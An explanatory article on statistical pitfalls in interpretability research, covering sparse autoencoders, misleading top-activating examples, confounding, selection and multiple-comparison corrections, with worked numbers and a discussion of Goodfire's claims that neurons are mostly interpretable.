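# Confounding and selection effects in the evidence for neural network features

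## How a feature gets its interpretation, and how the evidence can mislead

Interpretability research studies how a neural network turns its input into its output, and much of it assigns meanings to the network's internal parts. A researcher picks out a unit of the network's activity and claims that it represents legal language, the colour green, or deception. The evidence is usually when the unit is active and what happens when someone changes it. Two problems familiar from medicine and the social sciences can make this evidence misleading. One is confounding, where another property varies along with the concept and could have produced the observations by itself. The other is selection, where someone chose the examples, units or prompts by a rule connected with the result.

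### Neurons, directions and superposition

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector, which its layers then revise one after another. A neuron is one entry in such a list. A direction is a weighted combination of entries, and to measure how far a vector points along it one multiplies each entry by its weight and adds up the products. A feature is a neuron, a direction or a similar unit that somebody claims stands for something, and its activation is the number that tells how strongly it responds at one position of one input. (Many papers also use "feature" for the property in the text itself, which causes some confusion.)

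In large language models, neurons that stand for only one thing seem to be rare, and most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has dimensions by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates the effect in very small networks that had to pass five properties through two dimensions. When the properties were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon.

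Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart. The cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31, so a property present at strength 1 also produces a reading of 0.31 along each neighbour. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. A network can tolerate a good deal of it, because rare properties seldom occur together and because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But a direction can still be weakly active for reasons unrelated to the concept in its label. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that it remains open whether superposition is a correct account of large models or only a useful picture.

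### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition holds, an activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries is a sum over a much larger number $m$ of directions $f_j$, with nearly all of the coefficients $a_j$ equal to zero:

$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j, \qquad m \gg n$$

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second model that researchers train to recover this sum from the activations alone. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form. An encoder turns $x$ into a longer list $z$, a decoder rebuilds $x$ from $z$, and training minimises a loss with two terms:

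$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\mathrm{enc}} x + b^{\mathrm{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W^{\mathrm{dec}} z + b^{\mathrm{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\, \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 \right]$$

Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one latent, which is the SAE's candidate for a feature. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is inactive unless $x$ points far enough along its row of the encoder. Column $j$ of the decoder is the direction that latent $j$ adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total size of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Some newer variants drop this second penalty and limit the number of active latents directly. The dictionaries are large. Korznikov and colleagues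 trained 73,728 latents on one layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, 32 times the layer's dimension.

The loss does not refer to concepts, and the latents also depend on the training text. Sharkey and colleagues cite SAEs trained on general text that lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text had them. With some methods, correlations in the data can also confound the features at this stage, before anyone has looked at an example. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) compares how well several methods recover known concepts when pairs of concepts tend to occur together. For probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) and one SAE variant, the match between features and concepts held up to a correlation of 0.5 and then got worse. For another variant, which learns from paired examples, the match held up even at a correlation of 1.0.

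### The evidence for an interpretation

Training an SAE produces thousands of numbered latents without names. Researchers name a latent using several kinds of evidence, most of which also apply to neurons and directions.

- Top-activating examples: the researcher runs a large body of text through the network, sorts the passages by the feature's activation, and reads the highest ones for what they share. This is cheap and very common, although annotators who saw examples from different data sets gave the same direction in the language model BERT quite different meanings.
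- Differences between two sets of text, say honest and deceptive answers. Features whose average activation differs most between the sets become candidates for the concept.
- Attribution scores, which estimate how much an input word or an internal feature contributed to an output. Many rest on gradients, that is, on how fast the output changes when the part changes by a tiny amount, and a larger change may behave differently.
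- Automated explanation scores. A language model reads some strong examples and writes a one-sentence explanation. A model that sees the sentence then predicts the feature's activations on other passages, and the score records how well the predictions match.
- Interventions, in which the researcher changes an activation and watches the output. Ablation removes a feature's contribution, steering turns it up or down, and patching copies in a value from another run. If one copies activations from "the capital of Italy is" into "the capital of France is", for instance, the answer may move from Paris to Rome.

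Sharkey and colleagues regard the explanations this work produces as hypotheses and complain that the field has often mistaken them for conclusions.

### Three claims about one feature

The sentence "this feature represents deception" can mean that the feature activates when deception is present, that an observer can tell from its activation whether deception is present, or that the network uses that information to produce its output. Evidence for one claim does not by itself support the next.

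A feature can activate on most examples of a concept and still be a poor indicator of it. Suppose 100 sentences in a set of 10,000 are deceptive, and a feature activates on 95 of them. The 5 it misses are false negatives. If it also activates on a tenth of the other 9,900 sentences, it produces 990 false positives, where it activates without the concept being present. Only 95 of the 1,085 sentences that activate the feature, or about 9%, are then deceptive. Someone who tested the feature only on deceptive sentences would miss the false positives.

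A probe can also read information from a model's activations that the model does not need for its answer. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small models, with two layers and fewer than 140,000 parameters, on nested brackets such as ([{}]), where the right closing bracket depends on which bracket opened last. On the harder tasks, a probe could read the nesting depth from the activations with a correlation of about 0.67, yet removing the directions that carried depth did not lower accuracy. When the researchers blocked the model's attention to the bracket that opened last, accuracy on distant pairs fell by 0.967, compared with 0.014 when they blocked a random link. However, further interventions indicated that the depth and distance directions do help compute where the model attends. The ablation result therefore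 supports the claim that the depth directions are not necessary for the answer, but not the stronger claim that the model doesn't use them.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked for the same gap in Gemma-2-9B. They took a probe for truthfulness and ranked the latents of an SAE twice, by how closely each aligns with the probe and by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" is to it. The two top-100 lists shared 12 latents, compared with 0.61 expected by chance. Ablating shared latents flipped the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Probe-only latents, which ranked highly only for alignment with the probe, flipped about 6%, and random ones 1%. Some of that difference is expected, because the researchers picked the shared latents partly for their estimated effect on the answer. They therefore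 repeated the test on held-out data, which they had not used to find the latents. Shared latents flipped 12.2% of answers and probe-only ones 8.5%. The shared latents still had the larger effect, but the probe-only latents had more effect than the first test suggested.

Other models show this pattern to varying degrees. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), directions in two Llama models worked fairly well both for reading a concept's parent category from the activations and for changing the output. In Qwen3 14B, they often worked reasonably well for reading the category but poorly for changing the output. The reverse can also happen. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in vision models that count objects, patching certain middle-layer activations flipped the predicted count even though probes could recover little about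 the count from them.

How a model uses a feature also depends on the prompt. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, describe two features whose strongest examples both concern the colour green, and which both activate when the prompt asks for the colour of grass. Inhibiting one of them changed the answer from "Green" to "Red". Inhibiting the other had no effect on that prompt, but when the researchers asked for the hex code of green (the six characters that specify it on a web page), it changed the answer to the code for blue. The researchers then took ten groups of features with similar top examples and asked the model Claude Opus 4.7 to guess which feature in each would steer the output. Given only the top-activating examples, it ranked the right feature at 0.457 on average, on a normalised scale where 0 is perfect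 and random ordering gives 0.5. When the researchers also told it which later features each candidate connects to and which output words it promotes, the average fell to 0.355. The post presents these results as preliminary, and ten groups is a small sample, but the top examples seem to contain little information about a feature's causal effect.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort such claims using Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, which separates association, intervention and counterfactuals (what would have happened in this particular case). Their running example is refusal. If a layer's activations predict refusal, that supports the claim that refusal is decodable from that layer. They note that the activations may predict refusal because earlier layers encode a different concept that affects both. If changing the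 activations changes the refusal rate, that supports a claim about the effect of this change under the tested conditions, but it does not identify *the* refusal mechanism.

### Confounding

That rival explanation has the form of a confounder. In a comparison of two sets of text, the simplest diagram has two arrows, both starting from the same place:

style of the text → label

style of the text → activation

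Suppose a researcher takes deceptive sentences from film scripts and honest ones from an encyclopaedia, so that style determines the label. If a feature responds to informal speech, its activation will predict the label almost perfectly, even though deception has no effect on it. The researcher can remove this confounding by holding style fixed, for example by comparing deceptive with honest film dialogue. Testing on held-out sentences from the same two sources would not help, because style would still differ between the deceptive and honest sentences.

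Researchers often report the size of such a difference as Cohen's d, the difference between the two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B}{s_p}, \qquad s_p = \sqrt{\frac{(n_A-1)s_A^2 + (n_B-1)s_B^2}{n_A+n_B-2}}$$

Here $\bar{x}$, $s$ and $n$ are the mean, the standard deviation and the number of texts in each group. With mean activations of 3 and 2 and a pooled standard deviation of 2, d is 0.5. If activations in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a random text from the first group has a higher activation than a random text from the second about 64% of the time when d is 0.5, and about 92% of the time when d is 2. SAE latents are zero on most tokens, so the bell curves are only a rough guide. Confounding can also produce a large d. In the film-script example, style alone could produce a d of 2.

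### Selection

The second diagram has arrows that meet:

concept → activation ← other property

activation above a threshold → example kept

Epidemiologists use the term "collider" for a variable that two others influence. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that failing to adjust for a confounder can bias a result, as can adjusting for a collider, including by keeping only part of the sample. In the classic case, Berkson's bias, two risk factors that are unrelated in the general population can appear negatively correlated among hospital patients.

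Suppose a feature gains one unit of activation when a passage mentions a court and one unit when the style is archaic. In 1,000 passages, 100 mention a court, 100 are archaic, and 10 have both properties, as expected if the properties are independent. A researcher who keeps only passages with an activation of 2 sees ten archaic court reports and explains the feature as a detector of archaic court reports, although 180 of the 190 passages that activate it have just one of the two properties. Lowering the threshold to 1 produces a different error. All 90 of the kept passages in modern style mention a court, but only 10 of the 100 archaic ones do, so the two properties look negatively correlated.

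Besides applying a threshold to examples, the researcher may have selected the best-looking feature out of thousands, or kept only the prompts on which steering worked. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. Similarly, interpretability methods can return plausible explanations for networks with random weights.

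In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued early on that claims about features should be falsifiable. Their example of a bad hypothesis is that feature-selective neurons are the "foundation" of how a network functions, since no experiment could contradict it. Their strong version predicts that removing curve-selective neurons will lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective those neurons are. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network relies more on curves spread across many neurons, in which case removing the corresponding direction should do more damage than removing single neurons. The well-known "sentiment neuron" was already a cautionary case. Its activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative, but when later researchers ablated it, the network could still detect and label sentiment almost as well.

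## What the strongest activating examples leave out

The quickest way to interpret a feature is to sort passages by its activation and read the top ten or twenty. This is a reasonable place to start, because a feature usually adds more to later layers when it is strongly active, and weak activations may be only interference from neighbouring directions. But activation is also what the researcher wants to explain, so sorting by it selects cases by their outcome. The ten richest investors may all have taken big risks, but so may many people who lost everything, and interviewing only the richest would not reveal this. Similarly, the top passages for a feature leave out those where the concept it seems to represent occurs but the feature is inactive, and those where the feature is moderately active for some other reason.

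### One neuron with three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how misleading such a list can be. They ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, a Google language model from 2018. The sentences came from four datasets: questions from the website Quora (164,246), Wikipedia passages from a question-answering test (58,645), a random sample of Wikipedia (203,736) and online novels (198,085). The researchers took the last layer's vector at a marker token commonly used to represent the whole sentence, and treated each of the vector's 768 entries as a neuron.

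The Quora questions that most strongly activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In the question-answering passages, the top sentences began with a date and described an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In the top sentences from the novels, characters took a document, business card or walkie-talkie out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. Anyone who had used only one of these datasets would have reached a clear and confident interpretation of the neuron.

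To see how common this is, the researchers had two people annotate each set of ten sentences without telling them whether the sentences were the top ten by activation or chosen at random.

| What the annotators read | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Sentences that fit the pattern, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.89 |
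| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.05 |

Random directions gave patterns about as often as neurons did. With so few sets, the difference between 80% and 82% is too small to be meaningful. A readable pattern in a direction's top ten examples is therefore not evidence that the direction is special. Each neuron also had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the differences between the patterns to the datasets. Each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, and a simple classifier could usually tell from a sentence's vector which dataset it came from. The most extreme sentences in any direction therefore come from a different region in each dataset. The researchers attribute the existence of the patterns to BERT's placing similar sentences close together. As a result, the ten sentences furthest along a direction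 are often neighbours and share a topic that has nothing to do with the direction. Someone who inferred the meaning of "north" from a country's northernmost towns would be misled in the same way. In Italy those towns are alpine and mostly German-speaking, and in France they lie on the flat coast near Dunkirk.

The number of patterns found also depended on the annotator, with one finding an average of 0.56 per direction and another 1.6. Unusual sentences don't fully explain the illusion, because it persisted when the researchers left out the 10% of sentences furthest from the others. Such sentences were still heavily overrepresented among the top examples. In the Quora data, the most distant 1% filled 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared in the top ten of 56 neurons.

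"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" also found some directions with a consistent meaning. For 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, depending on the dataset, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. About 2% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four datasets, a small share but far more than expected by chance. The illusion may well be weaker for SAE latents than for BERT's sentence vectors, because SAE latents are inactive on most tokens and respond to single positions.

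### Precision and recall

A list of a feature's strongest activations can leave out a lot, even within one dataset. Suppose a feature activates on 10,000 tokens in a corpus of ten million. A researcher reads the top 100, finds that 95 belong to song titles, and writes "song titles" as the explanation. A colleague then labels the rest of the corpus and finds that only 2,000 of the 10,000 activating tokens belong to song titles, and that the feature is inactive on another 6,000 song-title tokens.

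Precision is the share of activating tokens that have the claimed property. Recall is the share of tokens with the property that activate the feature.

$$\text{precision in the top 100} = \frac{95}{100} = 95\%$$

$$\text{precision overall} = \frac{2{,}000}{10{,}000} = 20\%, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{2{,}000}{8{,}000} = 25\%$$

The explanation has some value. Song titles make up 0.08% of the corpus, and a token that activates the feature is 250 times as likely as a random token to belong to one. But anyone who used the feature to find song titles would miss three quarters of them, and four out of five tokens that activated it would not belong to a song title.

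Giving strong activations more weight can improve the explanation's precision, but how much depends on how quickly the activations fall off. If they average 10 in the top 100 and 1 elsewhere, the top 100 supply only 9% of the feature's total activation, and weighting each token by its activation raises precision from 20% to just 26%. If the rest average 0.01 instead, weighted precision is 88%. The top list looks the same in both cases, but a histogram of the activations would distinguish them.

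### Explanations written from the top and from the whole range

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, measured how much worse explanations are when a language model writes them from only the strongest activating examples. They compared three ways of choosing examples, using more than 500 SAE latents from Google's Gemma 2 9B. For each latent, Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation based on 40 short passages. These were taken from the top of the activation range, sampled at random from all activating passages, or drawn in equal numbers from each tenth (decile) of the range. A model then used the explanation to try to distinguish 100 activating passages, ten from each decile, from 100 non-activating ones.

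This test reverses the song-title calculation by treating the explanation as a predictor of the feature. Its sensitivity is the share of activating passages that the explanation covers, which for "song titles" would be 20%. Explanations from top examples were concise and specific. They were better at rejecting non-activating passages but covered fewer of the activating ones, and their coverage fell fastest in the lower deciles. Random and decile sampling gave nearly the same results, and both scored higher on average than top examples. Paulo and colleagues would have missed this difference if they had tested only on the strongest passages, as earlier work often did.

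In a typical failure, the model was given only a latent's top examples and explained the latent as the concept of a buffer that separates or protects things. When it was given examples from the whole activation range, its explanation also included zones, cushions, "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, which suggests that the latent responds partly to a string of letters. In detection, the task of predicting whether a passage activates the latent, the narrow explanation was right 74% of the time and the broad one 93%.

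For a second latent, however, the model wrote a better description when it saw only the top examples. That description, about food, leftovers and eating, scored 89%. When the model saw examples from the whole range, it wrote a vague sentence about words near prepositions and articles that signal possession or quantity, which scored 54%, hardly better than guessing. The weaker examples apparently obscured a pattern that was clear in the top ones.

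### Sampling more widely, and what it costs

Researchers often use the same examples to write an explanation and to test it, and the food case suggests separating the two steps. They can write the explanation from strong examples, then test it across the whole activation range and report precision for each decile. "Song titles, at high activation only" is a good explanation if the measured precision supports it. Testing this way requires more reading and gives somewhat imprecise estimates. With 100 sampled tokens, a true precision of 20% will usually produce an estimate between 12% and 28%.

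Testing an explanation also costs more than writing one. Paulo and colleagues estimate that explaining a million features with Llama 70B costs $200, while scoring 100,000 of them by detection costs $588, about 29 times as much per feature. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scorer, scoring 100,000 features costs about $5,500.

Recall is harder to measure than precision, because the researcher has to find examples of the concept without using the feature. In the example, one token in 1,250 belongs to a song title, so collecting 100 of them at random means reading about 125,000 tokens. Searching for known titles is quicker, but then the recall figure applies only to titles on the list. Sampling inactive tokens at random hardly helps, because the 6,000 song-title tokens that the feature misses make up 0.06% of all inactive tokens, and a sample of 100 has about a 6% chance of containing at least one.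 Paulo and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their own test. Random inactive passages seldom contain the word that activates a feature, so the test can't show whether the feature responds to that word everywhere or only in certain contexts. They suggest drawing harder counterexamples from passages that activate similar features.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several corpora, but this works only if the researcher ranks the examples from each corpus separately. When they compared two datasets on the same neuron, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped only 38% of the time. In a pooled ranking, one dataset would often have filled the whole list.

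Precision also depends on the corpus, even if the feature stays the same. If a music magazine's archive of the same size had ten times as many song titles, and the feature responded at the same rates, precision would rise from 20% to about 71% while recall stayed at 25%. Reports of precision should therefore name the corpus and say how often the concept appears in it.

Some features hardly appear in a given corpus. In a ten-million-token sample of web text, split into 256-token pieces, 30% of the latents in a 131,000-latent dictionary activated no more than 200 times and 15% never did. With text closer to the training data, those figures fell to 15% and 1%. The rarest latents have too few examples to sample across a range of activation strengths, and a "top twenty" may include every example in the corpus.

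### When selection hides a pattern

Selection can make features look less coherent than they are, as well as more. InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, has a neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, which Anthropic (2023) gave as a standard example of a polysemantic neuron. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) treats such neurons as the obstacle that stopped earlier work on the network, and reports that SAEs could split some of them into parts with narrower meanings.

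Researchers considered whether cats and cars might share a property that the neuron detects. The explainer *what are polysemantic neurons* gives sleekness as an example. If the neuron detected sleekness, snakes and ferrets should activate it too, but the explainer reports that only cats and cars activated neurons like this one in experiments.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, withdrew the standard reading of cases he had helped to make famous. He did so in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he presents as a working hypothesis. He concludes that the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese trade press account of the essay, reports his evidence that pointed fox faces, flames, the noses of cars and the V-shaped jets from a fireboat all activate the neuron, while round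 faces, balls and wheels suppress it.

On this account, the earlier mistake came partly from another way of finding the strongest example. Researchers had an algorithm adjust an image until the neuron's activation was as high as possible, instead of searching a dataset. The training data contained so many cats and dogs that these images developed whiskers and fur, so people took the neuron for an animal detector. Cammarata's team kept the algorithm closer to the activations that real photographs produce, and looked at what suppresses the neuron.

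The foxes and flames are direct evidence against the claim that only cats and cars activate this neuron. The sleekness test could reject sleekness, but not a shape that nobody had proposed. The new reading also implies, for example, that a V drawn on a blank background should activate the neuron and a disc should suppress it. As with "song titles", we still need to know how many of the activating images contain a V and how many images with a V activate the neuron. People can find a V in many photographs if they are looking for one, so those who label the images should not see the activations.

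His second case is a circuit in the same network where a car detector seemed to spread its signal over several dog neurons. Cammarata and a colleague had interpreted this as the network storing "car" in a combination of unrelated neurons for later layers to recover. He now writes that nothing in the network uses that combination. Leiphone reports that his team traced gradients and cut connections, and concluded that the "dog" neurons respond to symmetrical things that face the camera. Dogs dominated the top images because the training set contained many more dogs than cars.

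The essay's wider claim is that neurons rarely mix things arbitrarily. A neuron starts with one pattern and extends to related ones, as when a language-model neuron for "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization. He tested whether a shortage of neurons forces unrelated things together by cutting one InceptionV1 layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. According to Leiphone, the ten neurons were still interpretable but broader, and one combined ten detectors for curves at different angles.

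This is some evidence against superposition in that layer, but the growth story needs care because a reader can connect almost any two things with enough links. One of the essay's illustrations goes from rapeseed flowers through yellow and round things to broccoli. A record of each offshoot appearing in the neuron during training is much better evidence than a chain that someone builds afterwards. It would also help to know how often annotators find a plausible chain between randomly chosen concepts, for the same reason that the BERT study needed its random sentences.

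### How strong is strong enough?

Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. The audit counts each neuron's positive and negative sides as separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, although the two projects used different models and standards.

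He acknowledges that the result depends heavily on how strong an activation must be to count. Among strong activations in smaller samples, about 97% of cases looked non-arbitrary. Weaker activations include a wider range of material, though it is usually related. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", which the team's tool missed because it analyzed only the text before the activation.

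Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a similar case in Llama-3.1-8B. One neuron adds the word "John" to the output in two unrelated contexts: a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs alone, but its output looks simple, at least at the level of words. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, though a neuron could still add unrelated concepts on different occasions.

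*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, gives the best argument for concentrating on strong activations. When the team removed the weakest 92.2% of the activations of a newer Qwen model's expert neurons (explained below) on each pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. Descriptions of the neurons also predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would activate in a passage, compared with random text.

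The ablation result is evidence that weak activations matter less on ordinary text, which a top-ten list alone cannot show. But a small average rise in loss can hide a large effect on a few unusual inputs, and random text provides easy counterexamples. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

### Objections to the Goodfire results

The essay drew praise and sharp criticism. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, in which Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said that it makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but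 not a significant update for the field.

"Hunch" seems too harsh a word for the V-shape reading, which can be tested, but fairer for the claim about neurons in general. Hilton's figure and the 90% audit can both be roughly right, because a short label for what a neuron responds to doesn't explain how thousands of neurons together produce an answer. Newsroom America reports that Cammarata also regards the importance of neuron combinations as an open question.

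A third criticism returns to the choice of texts. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that researchers want interpretability mainly for behaviour that nobody expected, so success on familiar documents is weak evidence. testingthewaters asks which prompts and documents Goodfire used, and proposes harder ones: random sequences whose rule the model must learn from the prompt, gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts, and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). The post's suggested standard is that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. The lesson from BERT also applies to these inputs, where a wrong explanation would do more harm.

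inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, looked for selection inside the network itself. The Qwen model that Goodfire tested is a mixture of experts, in which a component called the router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. A neuron in one of these "experts" therefore encounters only the tokens that the router sends to it. In two other mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons looked unusually selective when measured on those tokens. But when the researchers sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent cleanness came from the sorting. They have not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on the token, so the result may not carry over.

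The same study tested how general the ablation result is across 23 open models, with the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each of those neurons has a clear label, explaining a single prediction requires combining far more of them in a larger model. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study of the 90% claim.

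## Choosing a few features from thousands

Researchers usually choose features to study by scoring thousands of SAE latents, for instance by how well each one separates two sets of text, and then looking closely at the few with the highest scores. Like reading only the strongest examples, this selects cases by their result. Some latents score highly by chance in that sample, and others because the score partly measures something the researchers did not intend.

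### The best of 32,000 useless features

Suppose a researcher records the activations of 32,000 latents on honest and deceptive texts, and none of the latents is related to deception. For each latent, the researcher calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference in activation at least as large as the observed one if there is no real difference. About 5% of the latents, or 1,600, will have a p-value below 0.05, much as some regions of the dead salmon's brain appeared to predict emotions. Latents that tend to activate together make this number vary more from sample to sample but don't change its average.

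The best of the 1,600 will look impressive. If the estimates follow a bell curve, about one in 16,000 lands more than 4 standard errors from zero, so two of the 32,000 should do so by chance. With $n$ texts in each group and no real difference, the standard error of Cohen's d is about $\sqrt{2/n}$. The largest d is therefore about

$$|d|_{\max} \approx 4\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With 50 texts per group this is 0.8, a large effect by the usual convention. With 1,000 per group it is about 0.2.

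Small samples also make real features hard to find. If we add one latent with a true d of 0.5, its difference with 50 texts per group is typically 2.5 standard errors, and about 400 of the useless latents will show a bigger one. With 1,000 per group it is 11 standard errors, and no useless latent will show a difference near that size. If the real latent ranks first in the small sample, its measured d must be around 0.8 or more, so the researcher will report an effect at least 60% too large. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated it in *Inference conditional on selection*, using ordinary 90% confidence intervals around the largest of many estimates. When there was no real signal, fewer than 1% of the intervals contained the true value. With a medium signal 78% did, and with a strong one 89%.

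A larger sample reduces errors due to chance but not confounding. In the film-script example, style alone could produce a d of 2, and more texts would only make that estimate more precise. Large samples also make weak confounders easier to mistake for discoveries. If a difference in style produces a d of 0.05, that is a quarter of a standard error with 50 texts per group, but 5 standard errors with 20,000.

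### Finding and testing on the same data

A researcher who picks the top latent and then tests it on the same texts will get a tiny p-value whether or not the latent is real. This practice is called double dipping, or circular analysis. Neufeld and her co-authors trace complaints about it to the 1940s and quote the statistician Leo Breiman, who called it "a quiet scandal" in 1992.

The circularity isn't always obvious. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a study of biological neurons that shows no overall change after a manipulation. The researchers then split the neurons by their activity before the manipulation, and find that activity rose in the neurons where it had been low and fell in those where it had been high. But a neuron that happened to have low activity in the first measurement will usually be more active in the second even without the manipulation. Someone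 who groups SAE latents by their activation on one prompt set, and then reports how each group changed from that same baseline, makes the same error.

The score used for ranking can also do the damage. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports two rankings of latents from small Pythia models (open language models from EleutherAI) that went wrong in this way. Ranking by how often a latent activates returned latents that were nearly always active, all of them with "the" as their top token. The second score divided a token's frequency among the latent's activations by its frequency in the whole text. Suppose the latent activates $f$ times in $N$ tokens, and catches all $c$ occurrences of a rare token. Then the score is

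$$\frac{c/f}{c/N} = \frac{N}{f}$$

and $c$ has dropped out, so a token seen three times can score as well as one seen three hundred times. The top twelve latents did have rare top tokens, with only 3 to 29 occurrences each. The researchers then required at least 60 occurrences before scoring a latent, and chose latents on one part of the text and judged them on another. (Rankings by explanation score can be unstable too.)

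### Held-out confirmation and corrections

The simplest remedy is to find features on some of the texts and test them on the rest.

1. Split the texts before looking at any activations. Keep passages from the same document together, because they resemble each other.
2. Rank the latents on the first part, pick ten, say, and write down the predicted direction of each difference.
3. Test only those ten on the second part, once, with a threshold of 0.05/10 = 0.005.
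4. Report the effect sizes from the second part.

A useless latent that scored 0.8 in the first part will score around zero in the second, give or take 0.2 with 50 texts per group. The real latent will score around 0.5, but with 50 texts per group it will pass the 0.005 threshold only about 40% of the time. With around 200 per group, it will pass almost always. A researcher who changes the list after seeing the second part needs new texts to test the changed list.

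A researcher testing all 32,000 latents can keep the probability of any false discovery below 5% with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. A latent then needs a p-value below 0.05/32,000, or about 0.0000016, which corresponds to a difference of 4.8 standard errors. With 50 texts per group, that requires a d of 0.96, so the real latent at 0.5 would nearly always fail. With 1,000 per group, it requires only 0.21. Because latents are zero on most tokens, p-values this small may be inaccurate when calculated from a normal distribution. A researcher can instead shuffle the labels a thousand times, record the largest difference among all latents each time, and accept a latent only if its difference under the true labels exceeds 95% of those maxima.

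The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, from 1995, accepts some false discoveries in return for finding more real ones. It controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false discoveries among the features selected. The researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\, q$$

and selects the first $k$ features, where $q$ is the tolerated rate. Say $q$ is 10% and the 200th smallest of 32,000 p-values is 0.0005. The limit for $k = 200$ is 0.000625, so at least these 200 pass. If nearly all latents were useless, about 16 of them would have a p-value below 0.0005 by chance, and 16 out of 200 is 8%. The rate is an average over repeated studies, so a particular list of 200 may contain more false features, and it doesn't tell anyone which ones they are. The standard proof also assumes that the tests are independent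 or positively related in a certain way, which a researcher cannot take for granted with SAE latents.

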